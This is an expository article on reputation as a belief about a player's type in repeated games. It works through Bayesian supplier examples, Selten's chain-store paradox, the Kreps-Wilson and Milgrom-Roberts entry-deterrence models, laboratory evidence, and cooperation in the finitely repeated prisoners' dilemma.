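# Reputation in repeated games as a belief about type, and how it differs from trust

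## Repeated games, types and reputation as a belief

In game theory, a player's reputation is what the other players believe about that player's type. A type is the set of characteristics, such as costs or fixed habits, that the player knows and the others can only guess at. The others revise their belief as they watch the player act. The player knows this, and may consider what they will conclude when deciding how to act.

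The everyday word "reputation" has much the same meaning. People speak of firms with a reputation for good service and governments with a reputation for being free of corruption. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that the word here links past behaviour to expectations of future behaviour. Wilson and Roth (2009), in *Reputations in games and markets*, add that a reputation is an attribute one party ascribes to another, so it is held by the audience rather than the party it describes. They also treat it as a state variable, a quantity shaped by past actions that affects future opportunities. A firm can therefore invest in its reputation or deplete it for profit.

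Kreps and Wilson (1982) remarked in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that writers on industrial competition had long alluded to such effects without modeling them formally. Their paper was one of three in a single issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* that supplied the models. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts wrote another, and all four economists wrote the third together.

### The vocabulary of repeated games

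A stage game is a single encounter in which each player chooses an action, and the combination of actions determines what each player gets. In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game again and again, either a fixed number of times or without end. The history is the list of what has happened so far, and a strategy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history.

Payoffs that come later usually count for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a player values the next period relative to this one. At 0.9, a payment of 100 next period is worth 90 today, and a payment of 2 in every period forever, starting now, is worth 20. A player with a factor near 1 is patient. A long-lived player stays for the whole game and weighs today's gain against later consequences, while a short-lived player plays for one period and does whatever is best in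 that period. Much of the theory pairs one long-lived player with a series of short-lived ones, such as a firm with customers who each buy once but can find out how earlier customers fared.

How much players can find out depends on the monitoring. They see past actions exactly under perfect monitoring, but only noisy signals of those actions under imperfect monitoring. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses a meal as an example of the imperfect case. Diners cannot see how much effort went into the cooking, but they can tell whether the food was good. Effort makes a good meal more likely but does not guarantee it.

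A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Subgame perfect equilibrium is stricter because it requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories they would never produce. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

### A belief about a supplier

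Suppose a buyer knows that there are two types of supplier, one that always delivers and one that delivers half the time, at random. The buyer's prior, the belief held before any dealings, is that a new supplier has a 0.1 probability of being the type that always delivers. The supplier then delivers the first order.

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the belief after the evidence. Out of 1,000 such suppliers, 100 always deliver, and about 450 of the other 900 deliver on a first order. After one delivery, the posterior that a supplier is reliable is therefore 100/550, or about 0.18. About 112 of the 900 deliver three times in a row, which puts the posterior at about 0.47 after three deliveries. After ten in a row, it is 0.99. A single failure reduces it to zero permanently, because the reliable type never fails.

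That posterior is the supplier's reputation. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) likewise defines a long-lived player's reputation at a given history as the opponents' belief about that player's type.

The collapse to zero comes from an extreme assumption, that the best type is perfect. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, gives the formula for the more forgiving case. Let a good seller succeed with probability *a* and a bad one with a lower probability *b*, and let µ₀ be the prior that the seller is good. After S successes and F failures, the posterior is

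µ = µ₀ aˢ (1 − a)ᶠ / [ µ₀ aˢ (1 − a)ᶠ + (1 − µ₀) bˢ (1 − b)ᶠ ]

where the raised s and f stand for the two counts. If the good supplier delivers nine times in ten and the bad one still half the time, three deliveries raise a prior of 0.1 to about 0.39, and one failure after that brings it back to 0.11. So the failure undoes nearly all that the three deliveries had built, but the supplier can start again. Over a long enough record the belief settles on the truth.

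A track record, a reputation and a score are different things. The track record is the tally of deliveries and failures. The reputation is what a buyer infers from that evidence, so two buyers with the same record can hold different beliefs. After three deliveries from the supplier in the first example, a buyer who began at 0.5 would be at 0.89, while one who began at 0.1 would be at 0.47. A score is a number that somebody computes from the record, such as the share of orders that arrived. Three deliveries out of three and thirty out of thirty both score 100 per cent, but the longer run would leave even the buyer who began at 0.1 almost certain of the supplier's type.

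None of these is the supplier's actual type. One unreliable supplier in eight will deliver three times in a row by luck, and will then have the same reputation as a reliable one.

### A supplier with an audience

So far, the supplier's type has determined how often it delivers, and only the buyer has reasoned. In a game, the ordinary supplier chooses how often to deliver, knowing that buyers will draw conclusions about its type.

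A normal type chooses its actions to maximise its own payoff, while a commitment type follows a fixed strategy whatever the consequences, like the supplier that always delivers. Mailath and Samuelson note that the distinction is not sharp, since a modeller can equally well describe a commitment type as a player whose tastes make that strategy the best in all circumstances. The other players usually think the normal type is far more likely, so the game differs only slightly from one in which everybody knows everything.

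Once the normal type has a choice, how much buyers can learn from a delivery depends on how likely they think the normal type is to deliver. If they expect it to deliver with probability *e*, one delivery moves a prior µ to µ / [µ + (1 − µ)e]. With *e* at 0.5, a prior of 0.1 rises to 0.18, as before. With *e* at 0.9, it rises only to 0.11. With *e* at 1, it does not move, because both types behave alike, which economists call pooling. With *e* at 0, the normal type never delivers, so one delivery proves that the supplier is the reliable type, which is a case of separation.

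Buyers' beliefs thus depend on what they expect the normal supplier to do, and what it does depends on their beliefs, so an equilibrium has to determine both at once. Cabral works this out for a seller that operates for two periods. Buyers pay in advance. They value a working product at 1 and a faulty one at 0, so the price equals their estimate of the probability that the product works. One type of seller always supplies a working product. The normal type chooses the probability *e* that its product works, at a cost that rises more and more steeply as *e* increases.

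In the second period the normal type makes no effort, because it has already been paid and has no later buyer to impress. In the first period it makes some effort, because a broken product would reveal its type and the next buyer would pay nothing. If the product works, the next buyer pays the posterior probability that the seller is the reliable type. The normal type raises its effort until the marginal cost equals that price, and in equilibrium buyers correctly anticipate the effort it chooses.

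Suppose that effort costs *e*²/2. With a prior of 0.1, the condition is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*e*) = *e*, which gives an effort of about 0.28. A normal seller, with no taste for honest dealing, therefore supplies a working product more than a quarter of the time, only because buyers think there is a one-in-ten chance that it is the honest type. With a prior of 0.5, effort rises to about 0.62. Cabral finds that, in general, a seller in this model with a better initial reputation has more to lose and works harder to keep it. If buyers are certain that they face the normal type, effort is zero in both periods, and it is also zero in every period of any longer finite game.

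Games like this need a notion of equilibrium that covers beliefs as well as actions, and Kreps and Wilson use sequential equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be optimal from every point in the game onwards, given what that player believes there, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. If every type is sure to deliver, a failure has probability zero, so the rule does not apply and the modeller must stipulate what buyers would infer from one. Whether the strategies form an equilibrium can depend on that stipulation.

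### Two approaches that share a word

Economists also use "reputation" when there is no uncertainty about types. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach. They call the approach that does involve uncertainty about types the adverse-selection approach, after the economic term for dealings in which one side has hidden characteristics.

The usual illustration of the interpretive approach is the prisoners' dilemma, here with Mailath's payoffs (the row player's comes first):

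| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose the game repeats for ever and both players follow the rule "cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever". A player who defects gets 3 now and 0 afterwards. A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) with a discount factor of δ. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting whenever δ is at least one third.

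The threat of punishment alone sustains cooperation between these players, and permanent defection by both sides is also an equilibrium of the same game. It is therefore harmless to say that the players have a reputation for cooperating, which the first defection would destroy, but doing so adds nothing to the analysis.

It also gives the players no reason to infer future cooperation from past cooperation. Both knew each other's payoffs from the start, so they learn nothing from a hundred rounds of cooperation. The remaining game is identical to the original, with the same possible equilibria. If they expect cooperation in round 101, they do so for the same reason as in round 1, which is that their equilibrium prescribes it.

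An equilibrium can even prescribe defection after a long record of cooperation. For example, the players could plan to cooperate for 100 rounds, defect in round 101, cooperate in round 102, and keep alternating, with permanent defection as the punishment for any departure. If the discount factor is at least 0.6, neither player gains by departing. An observer who saw the first 100 rounds and predicted more cooperation would be wrong about round 101.

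The adverse-selection approach supplies the missing connection by making others unsure of the player's type. Because the type persists, conduct in one round can reveal something that matters in the next, so the player spends effort or money to change the others' beliefs. Mailath and Samuelson speak of "reputation effects" only where this uncertainty restricts equilibrium payoffs or behaviour in ways that the game without it does not. Cabral uses "reputation" only for this approach and calls cooperation backed by punishment "trust", a word that more commonly means one party's willingness to depend on another in a given matter while exposed to loss.

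In practice the two mechanisms can operate together, and buyers can then become certain of what a supplier will do while learning little about its type. Mailath constructs such a case, adapted here to the supplier. Suppose buyers assign probability 0.1 to a supplier that always delivers, 0.1 to one that never does, and 0.8 to the normal type, which delivers every time because buyers would desert it for good after a failure. The first delivery rules out the supplier that never delivers and raises the probability of the always-delivering type from 0.1 to 0.11, where it stays even after a thousand more deliveries. Buyers are by then certain that the next order will arrive, but they think the supplier is only slightly more likely to be the always-delivering type than they did at the start. Wolitzky makes the same point more generally: a player who always takes a certain action need not convince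 others that it is committed to the action, only that it will take it.

The weakness of the adverse-selection approach is the choice of types. Kreps and Wilson admitted that they had replaced arbitrary assumptions about how people behave with arbitrary assumptions about what people know. They suspected that a clever enough choice of small doubts could produce almost any result, and they saw no basis in game theory for choosing among those doubts. They were largely right. Wolitzky describes a 1986 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin for long finite games between long-lived players. For any feasible payoffs that every player prefers to those of a one-round equilibrium, some small chance of a suitably tailored commitment type yields an equilibrium with payoffs close to them.

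The predictions are much firmer when one patient player faces a series of short-lived players, and they hold even when many other types are possible, as long as the right type is among them. Mailath notes, however, that if customers suspect only that a firm might be a type that never makes an effort, the set of Nash equilibria is much the same as if they had no doubts.

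## How a chain store gains a reputation for fighting entry

A large firm sometimes responds to a new rival by cutting its prices until both lose money. Economists call this predation, and around 1980 many thought it irrational. The price war is expensive, a rival who knows that the low prices are temporary can wait, and if the rival does leave, the high prices that follow attract another. The usual counterargument was that the firm fights one rival to deter others. Milgrom and Roberts mention cases that may fit in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982). Shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, and IBM seems to have feared that a mild response to firms selling equipment for its computers would encourage more of them.

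In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that this defence fails in a simple model. A chain store has a monopoly in each of twenty towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and these entrants decide one after another whether to enter. If one does, the monopolist can either fight it or acquiesce, which means sharing the market peacefully. Kreps and Wilson write the payoffs in each town as follows, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1:

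| | Entrant | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | *a* |
| Entrant enters, monopolist acquiesces | *b* | 0 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

With a single town, once the entrant has come in, the monopolist gets 0 if it acquiesces and −1 if it fights, so it acquiesces. The entrant foresees this and enters. In another Nash equilibrium, the entrant stays out because it expects a fight. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because the monopolist would not want to carry out its threat if the entrant came in.

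Selten reasoned backwards from the last of the twenty towns. The monopolist has no later entrants to deter there, so it acquiesces and the entrant enters, whatever has happened before. In the nineteenth town, a fight would cost money and could not change the outcome in the twentieth, so the monopolist acquiesces there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town. Every entrant therefore enters and the monopolist never fights, even though fighting the first few entrants seems an obvious way to keep out the rest.

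Even nineteen fights would not change what the last entrant expects. It is certain of the monopolist's payoffs, so it ignores the fights, even though it had been just as certain that they would not happen. Selten did not expect real people to reason like this, and he attributed the discrepancy to the limits of human rationality. In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) proposed that players should assign their own probabilities to every later move and plan around those. An entrant that has seen fighting and expects it to continue then stays out. Kreps and Wilson wanted to avoid this kind of assumption about behaviour.

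The paradox also disappears if there is no last town. Milgrom and Roberts show that, with an endless series of entrants and a patient monopolist, there is an equilibrium in which entrants stay out. They expect the monopolist to fight, because acquiescing once would lead all later entrants to come in. Cooperation in repeated games can be sustained by the same kind of threat, and this explanation has the same weakness because too many other equilibria exist. In one the monopolist never fights, and in others it lets entrants into some towns, such as every hundredth, and deters them everywhere else.

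### A monopolist that might like fighting

Kreps and Wilson kept the assumption that there is a last town, but made the entrants slightly uncertain about the monopolist's payoffs. Entrants now give a small probability to a "strong" monopolist, which gets 0 from fighting and −1 from acquiescing, the reverse of the figures in the table. Perhaps its costs are unusual, or it enjoys being tough. The "weak" monopolist has the payoffs in the table and is the normal type of the previous section. Only the monopolist knows its own type, but every entrant sees what happened in earlier towns.

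Entrant numbers count down, so entrant 1 is the last. The monopolist's reputation is *p*, the probability that entrants currently assign to its being strong. An entrant gains *b* from a peaceful reception and loses 1 − *b* in a fight, so it enters if it thinks the chance of a fight is below *b*. Only a strong monopolist fights in the last town, so entrant 1 enters if *p* is below *b*.

Now suppose that entrant 2 has entered and *p* is below *b*. If entrants expected a weak monopolist always to acquiesce, they would conclude from a fight that the monopolist was strong. Entrant 1 would stay out, and a weak monopolist would lose 1 by fighting but then gain *a*. If entrants expected a weak monopolist always to fight, they would learn nothing from a fight. Entrant 1 would enter anyway, and the weak monopolist would lose 1 and gain nothing. Neither expectation can be right, so the weak monopolist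 has to randomise. It fights just often enough for a fight to raise the belief to exactly *b*, which leaves entrant 1 indifferent. Entrant 1 then stays out with probability 1/*a*, which makes the expected gain from fighting equal to the loss and leaves the weak monopolist indifferent too.

Since a strong monopolist always fights, the belief after a fight is *p* divided by the overall chance of a fight. For the belief to reach *b*, that chance must be *p*/*b*. Entrant 2 enters if the chance is below *b*, which means if *p* is below *b*². One more step back gives *b*³ for entrant 3, and so on. The whole equilibrium is:

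- Entrant *n* stays out if *p* is above *b*ⁿ and enters if *p* is below it. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/*a*.
- A strong monopolist always fights.
- A weak monopolist acquiesces to entrant 1. Against any earlier entrant, it fights for certain if *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise with probability (1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹].
- A fight raises the belief to *b*ⁿ⁻¹ if it was lower and leaves it alone if it was not. One acquiescence reduces it to zero for the rest of the game.

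### The last four towns

Kreps and Wilson's example has *b* = 1/2 and a prior of 1/10. The table covers the example for as long as the monopolist fights every entry.

| Entrant | Stays out above | Belief on arrival | Entrant's choice | Chance that a weak monopolist would fight | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or earlier | 0.031 or less | 0.1 | Stays out | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | Stays out | 7/9 | 0.125 |
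| 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | Enters | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Indifferent | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent | 0 | – |

Suppose there are twenty towns, and each uncontested town is worth 2 to the monopolist. If entrant 20 came in, a weak monopolist that acquiesced would save 1 but lose sixteen uncontested towns worth 32 in total. It would therefore fight, so entrant 20 stays out. The same holds for each entrant down to entrant 5, though the monopolist would have less to lose.

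A weak monopolist would no longer be certain to fight entrant 4. But the chance of a fight, counting both types of monopolist, is still 0.8, and entry is worthwhile only if that chance is below 0.5. So entrant 4 stays out, and the belief is still 0.1 when entrant 3 decides.

Entrant 3 enters because the chance of a fight is 0.4, which is low enough to make entry worth the risk. Out of 1,000 such monopolists, all 100 strong ones fight, and so do 300 of the 900 weak ones. Since 100 of the 400 that fight are strong, a fight raises the belief that the monopolist is strong from 0.1 to 0.25. The other 600 show that they are weak by not fighting, so entrants 2 and 1 both enter without resistance.

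If the monopolist did fight, entrant 2 is indifferent and stays out with probability 1/2, given that an uncontested town is worth 2 to the monopolist. If entrant 2 stays out, nobody learns anything new, so the belief stays at 0.25 and entrant 1 enters. If entrant 2 enters and the monopolist fights again, the belief rises to 0.5 and entrant 1 is indifferent. A weak monopolist acquiesces if entrant 1 enters.

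A weak monopolist thus keeps seventeen of the twenty towns to itself without fighting and earns 34, whereas it would earn nothing if entrants were sure it was weak. Throughout that time, entrants believe there is only a 10% chance that it is strong, but they stay out because either type would fight.

The prior can be far smaller than 1/10. With *b* still at 1/2, a prior of one in a thousand is enough to keep out all but the last nine entrants, because *b*¹⁰ is 1/1,024, and a prior of one in a million keeps out all but the last nineteen. An entrant who comes in must think the probability of a fight is no greater than *b*, so a fight multiplies the belief by at least 1/*b*, which here is two. Because the belief cannot exceed 1, the monopolist may have to fight only a limited number of entries, regardless of the number of towns. The average payoff per town therefore approaches *a* as the number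 of towns grows, as long as the prior is above zero. With a prior of zero, the average payoff is zero.

The size of *b* matters much more than these examples suggest. At *b* = 0.9, an entrant could gain nine times what it could lose, and each fight raises the belief by only about a ninth. A prior of one in a thousand then leaves the last 65 towns exposed, so a chain with twenty towns would have no protection.

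This reputation for toughness benefits the monopolist by keeping others out, which harms the entrants and probably customers, whereas the supplier in the previous section wanted a reputation that would attract buyers. Kreps and Wilson's method works for both, and with a different type it can explain cooperation in a prisoners' dilemma. They also conceded that they had made the reputation very easy to destroy. A monopolist that would lose its entire reputation by acquiescing once has an unusually strong reason to fight, and they thought that reputations are generally more powerful when they are more fragile.

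### What the result depends on

The monopolist must care enough about later towns. Kreps and Wilson find that the reputation effect survives discounting, given enough towns, if the discount factor is above 1/(*a* + 1), where *a* is the value of an uncontested town. Below that, even an endless run of uncontested towns would not make up for the loss from one fight. When *a* is 2, the minimum is only a third, but the discount factor covers the time between one potential entrant and the next. If entrants appear only every ten years, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 per year has one of about 0.35 per decade, just above the minimum. Milgrom and Roberts likewise conclude that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it.

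Entrants must also find out about earlier fights and think them relevant. A chain store that fights in secret deters nobody, and entrants will learn little from a fight in one town about how the store would act in another if they think the two markets have nothing in common.

The result also depends on what entrants infer from moves they did not expect. For two towns, *b* = 1/2 and a prior of 2/3 that the monopolist is strong, Kreps and Wilson describe a sequential equilibrium in which the first entrant comes in and both types of monopolist acquiesce. The second entrant stays out after an acquiescence but would enter after a fight, because a fight would lower its belief that the monopolist is strong to 1/4. Bayes' rule allows this inference because a fight has probability zero in that equilibrium. But the inference is odd, since a monopolist that likes fighting is surely at least as likely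 to fight unexpectedly as one that does not. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring "plausible" beliefs, under which a fight never makes the monopolist look weaker than an acquiescence would. With that condition, the course of play in their main equilibrium is the only one possible, unless the prior exactly equals one of the thresholds.

Milgrom and Roberts avoid the problem by modelling the doubt differently. Their monopolist always loses by fighting, but entrants allow a small chance that it is a commitment type in the strict sense, one that follows a fixed rule of fighting every time. The firm's costs and the entrants' alternatives also vary, and the game has just one sequential equilibrium. Suppose a fight gives an entrant 0, a peacefully shared market gives it 1, and every entrant could earn at least 0.75 elsewhere. A monopolist that always fights then faces at most four entries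 if entrants initially put the chance of the fixed rule at one in a thousand, nine if one in a million, and fourteen if one in a billion.

Milgrom and Roberts suggest several reasons why entrants might have this doubt. The firm may be playing a larger game that the entrants cannot see. Its decisions are made jointly by many people and need not maximise any single objective. It may have misjudged how entrants will react. Or it may have bound itself in advance to fight, for example through its managers' contracts.

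Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, found that the last of these does not work. In their model, a tough monopolist is one that can commit itself to a fixed plan for every town before the game starts. Entrants observe all past actions perfectly, but they observe the plan with a small chance of error. The only equilibrium outcome is Selten's, with entry in every town and no fights.

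The argument is easiest to follow when entrants cannot see the tough monopolist's plan at all. Suppose the plan includes some fights, and consider the last town where it calls for one. Everyone after that will enter anyway, so a fight in this town cannot deter later entrants. Planning it makes sense only if the entrant in this town is certain to stay out. But a weak monopolist will have copied the plan so far, so the entrant has learned nothing about the monopolist's type, and it knows that a weak monopolist would acquiesce now. If the prior probability that the monopolist is tough is low, the entrant enters. The tough monopolist would therefore do better to drop this fight, so no plan that includes a fight can be part of an equilibrium. Letting entrants see the plan with a small error changes nothing, because they already know what a tough monopolist would choose in equilibrium and attribute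 any other announcement to error.

This is a serious objection to explaining toughness as a choice. It is weaker against Kreps and Wilson's own model, where the strong monopolist prefers to fight once an entrant has arrived and so needs no commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter also ruled out plans that leave some decisions to chance, and they acknowledge that allowing such plans might produce another equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value.

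News from outside the game can also weaken the reputation. Dilmé and Kolb (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, add a public signal in each period that reveals a little about the monopolist's type, whatever the monopolist does. A longer game makes a reputation more valuable but also brings more news, which gradually exposes a weak monopolist. They prove that if the cost of a fight is below a certain threshold, a long enough game still deters early entrants, whatever the monopolist's initial reputation. Above that threshold, a monopolist whose initial reputation is poor enough faces entry from the start, however long the game. This is true even if the monopolist values all periods equally, because it can expect only a finite number of periods without entry before the news exposes it, which limits the losses it will accept from fighting.

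### Doubt about what others know

Selten's argument requires the monopolist's weakness to be common knowledge, which means that every entrant knows about it, knows that the others know, knows that the others know that they know, and so on without end. Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which every player knows that the monopolist is weak, but the monopolist still deters entry.

There are two towns, with an early entrant and a late one. Each can earn 0.8 by staying out, 1 by entering peacefully and 0 in a fight. A fight costs the monopolist 0.2, and an uncontested town is worth 1. Three situations are equally likely:

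| Situation | Monopolist | Does the early entrant know the type? | Does the late entrant know the type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always fights | Yes | No |
| B | Weak | Yes | No |
| C | Weak | Yes | Yes |

The late entrant cannot tell A from B, and the monopolist cannot tell B from C, so a weak monopolist does not know whether the late entrant has learned that it is weak.

Suppose the situation is C and the early entrant enters. If the monopolist acquiesces, the late entrant will enter too, in B as well as in C, and the monopolist will get nothing. If the monopolist fights, it loses 0.2, but in B the late entrant would still think A and B equally likely. It would then expect 0.5 from entering and stay out, because it can get 0.8 elsewhere. The monopolist thinks B and C equally likely, so fighting gives it a one-half chance of earning 1, and its expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. It therefore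 fights. The early entrant knows that the monopolist is weak, but it can also work out that the monopolist would fight, so it stays out.

If reputation is a belief about type, the monopolist therefore has none with the early entrant. It deters that entrant through the reputation it may still have with someone else. Kreps and Wilson, who credit Milgrom with this observation, thought common knowledge was a very strong assumption about any real market.

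### When the entrant has a reputation too

So far, the entrants have had no private information. Kreps and Wilson also consider a monopolist that faces the same entrant repeatedly and doesn't know whether the entrant is strong or weak. A strong entrant prefers to enter even when a fight is certain, so a weak one reveals its type if it stays out even once, just as a weak monopolist does by acquiescing. Each has a reason to hold out in the hope that the other will give in, a situation economists call a war of attrition.

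They solve a version in which play is continuous. Take *a* = 2 and *b* = 1/2 again, and suppose each side thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the other is strong. While they fight, a weak monopolist loses 1 per unit of time and a weak entrant loses 1/2. If the entrant gives in with time *t* left, the monopolist gets 2*t*. If the monopolist gives in, the entrant gets *t*/2. The monopolist stands to gain more relative to what it loses by fighting, so in equilibrium only the weak entrant may give in at the very start, which it does with a probability of about 0.76.

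If the entrant comes in instead, the belief that it is strong jumps from 0.1 to about 0.32. From then on, each weak player is indifferent between giving in and fighting a moment longer, because the expected gain from the small chance that the other will give in just offsets the loss from fighting. Both players seem more likely to be strong as the fight continues. Halfway through the game, the believed probability of being strong is 0.2 for the monopolist and about 0.45 for the entrant. Any weak player has given in by the time nine tenths of the game has passed, so if both are still fighting, each knows the other is strong.

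The entrant's reputation reduces a weak monopolist's expected payoff by about a third. If the initial chance of a strong entrant were above 0.32, the weak monopolist would be the one that might give in at once, and would expect to earn nothing. So a reputation for toughness is worth much less against an opponent who can build one too. Milgrom and Roberts saw a close match in the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee into eastern American markets where Maxwell House was established. They thought those wars might well explain why the company never took Folger's into New York City.

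The struggle requires both sides to play in later rounds. If a different entrant comes each time, and all entrants are of the same type, a weak first entrant nearly always stays out because it has no later rounds in which to use a reputation.

### Evidence from the laboratory

The best-known test of the model is *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994). One participant played the monopolist for eight periods against a series of different entrants. A weak monopolist earned more in any single period by accepting entry, while a strong one always earned more by fighting it. The experimenters included strong monopolists in only some sessions.

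Weak monopolists often fought entrants in the early periods, as the reputation argument would suggest. They did so even in sessions without strong monopolists, where Selten's reasoning rules out fighting. Players may have brought their own doubts about each other into the laboratory, as Milgrom and Roberts would expect. Or, as Selten thought, they may not have reasoned backwards from the end. High rates of fighting alone don't show which explanation is right. Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's specific predictions and found important departures from more general sequential equilibrium models.

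Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) doubt that the experiment reveals much about real markets, because participants playing the monopolist could only fight or acquiesce, whereas a real firm sets a price. Experiments with richer markets have given mixed results, and in one classroom version the incumbents only sometimes ended up with a monopoly. Bruttel and Glöckner concluded that no experimental design yet produced predatory pricing reliably enough to study how competitors and consumers react to it.

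## Cooperation in a prisoners' dilemma with a known end

The backward reasoning from the chain store game also rules out cooperation between two players who would both gain from it. We can use the earlier prisoners' dilemma with its payoffs halved, which doesn't change the players' incentives. Each player now gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1.5, and the cooperator gets −0.5. The two players, Row and Column, play 100 rounds, see each other's past moves exactly, and add up their payoffs without discounting.

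In round 100 both players defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. Cooperating in round 99 could not change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to round 1. Each player ends with 0 instead of the 100 they would have received if both had cooperated in every round.

Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, points out that defecting in every round is the only Nash outcome of this game, so the argument does not need subgame perfection, unlike the argument for the chain-store game. A player who planned to cooperate in the last round would always do better by defecting there, and the same then holds for each earlier round.

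The argument requires common knowledge of the number of rounds, and *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from this makes cooperation possible. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the known last round but relaxed the assumption that each player is certain that the other is self-interested.

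### A small chance of tit-for-tat

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the model, Column assigns a small probability *q* to Row being able to play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is the normal type, and Column is certainly normal. Row's reputation is Column's current value of *q*, which starts here at 0.1.

A normal Row reveals her type if she makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make. Both players then know that they are in the ordinary game, so they defect for the rest of it and earn nothing more. A normal Row therefore always answers a defection with a defection, because cooperating would reveal her type and also lower her payoff in the current round.

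If *n* rounds remain and Column cooperated in the previous round, he could keep cooperating until Row defects, and then defect for good. Against a genuine tit-for-tat player, this earns him 1 in every round. At worst, a normal Row defects at once and he loses 0.5. He can therefore expect at least 0.1*n* − 0.45. If he instead defects from now on, he gets at most 1.5, because Row will answer every defection with her own. With 20 or more rounds left, cooperating until Row defects is therefore the better plan, even if he expects a normal Row to defect immediately.

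This gives a normal Row a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. While she does so, her total can never fall more than 2 behind Column's, because he has to let her take back what he gained before he can exploit her again. She can therefore nearly match what Column can secure for himself, which is a lot when many rounds remain. If she instead defects while Column cooperates, she gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards.

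Kreps and colleagues compare that 1.5 with the least that Row can expect from cooperating, allowing for the chance that Column defects in the current round. Let *a* be the payoff from defecting on a cooperator and *b* the payoff from cooperating with a defector, here 1.5 and −0.5. Row is sure to play tit-for-tat as long as the number of rounds left is greater than

(2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*) / *q*

With *q* at 0.1, this is 52. Before the last 52 rounds, then, a normal Row plays exactly as a genuine tit-for-tat player would. Because both types behave identically in those earlier rounds (pooling), Column's belief stays at 0.1 however long Row cooperates.

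### Why Column goes along with a likely imitator

Column thinks the odds are nine to one that Row is only imitating. That doesn't matter to him yet, because either type will respond to his moves the same way. If he defects once and then cooperates again, he gets 1.5 and then −0.5, for a total of 1. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned him 2.

Column would cooperate even if he knew that Row was normal, as long as Row was not sure that he knew. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Row is almost certainly normal and Column almost certainly knows it, but Row cannot tell whether he does. She plays tit-for-tat to try to deceive him. He isn't deceived, but he acts as if he were because he earns more that way. They also describe a version in which Row knows that Column knows, and the only uncertainty left is Column's, about whether Row knows this. The players still cooperate until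 near the end. The early entrant in Milgrom and Roberts' example stayed out for a similar reason, although it knew that the monopolist was weak.

### The last rounds

In round 100, Column defects even if he is certain that Row is a tit-for-tat player, because she will have no chance to retaliate. A normal Row can't influence that decision, so she has no reason to cooperate in round 99 and defects.

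Column's choice in round 99 depends on how likely he thinks it is that Row is a genuine tit-for-tat player. Suppose he cooperated in round 98. If Row is genuine, cooperating again gets him 1 now and 1.5 in round 100, when he defects on her. Defecting in round 99 gets him 1.5 and then nothing, so cooperating leaves him better off by 1. If Row is normal, he loses 0.5 by cooperating. He therefore cooperates in round 99 only if he puts the chance that Row is genuine at one third or more.

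A belief that has stayed at 0.1 is too low. It can rise to one third only if a normal Row might already have defected by then, because only then is her continued cooperation evidence that she isn't normal. Column therefore begins to learn about Row's type from her conduct only when cooperation is already at risk. Kreps and colleagues found this final phase too complex to describe in full, so they proved a limit on its length instead.

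In every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects is below a constant that depends on *q* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. Some equilibria include pointless early defections, but there cannot be many because each one lowers Column's payoff. If we exclude any equilibrium that another would improve on for one player without making the other worse off, nobody defects while more than 53 rounds remain. Both players therefore cooperate in at least 47 rounds of a 100-round game and at least 947 rounds of a 1,000-round game.

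The limit grows quickly as the doubt shrinks, from 503 rounds when *q* is one in a hundred to 5,003 when *q* is one in a thousand. In the chain-store example with *b* at 1/2, a prior of one in a thousand left only the last nine towns exposed to entry.

These figures are upper limits, which Kreps and colleagues describe as loose. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and a Row who is certain to play tit-for-tat, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although defection would be expected only in the last one. But the theorem does not guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round game with a small *q*, and ten rounds is a common length in experiments.

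### Why tit-for-tat?

The general objection to reputation models, that the outcome depends on the assumed types, applies here too, as an example from Kreps and colleagues shows. Suppose Column thinks Row may enjoy mutual cooperation so much that she would rather cooperate with him than exploit him. If his own payoffs are not in doubt, the only sequential equilibrium is defection throughout. Column is sure to defect in the last round, so even this friendlier Row would defect then too, and the usual argument extends defection back to round 1. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, cooperates in the last round if Column cooperated in the round before, even though he is about to defect.

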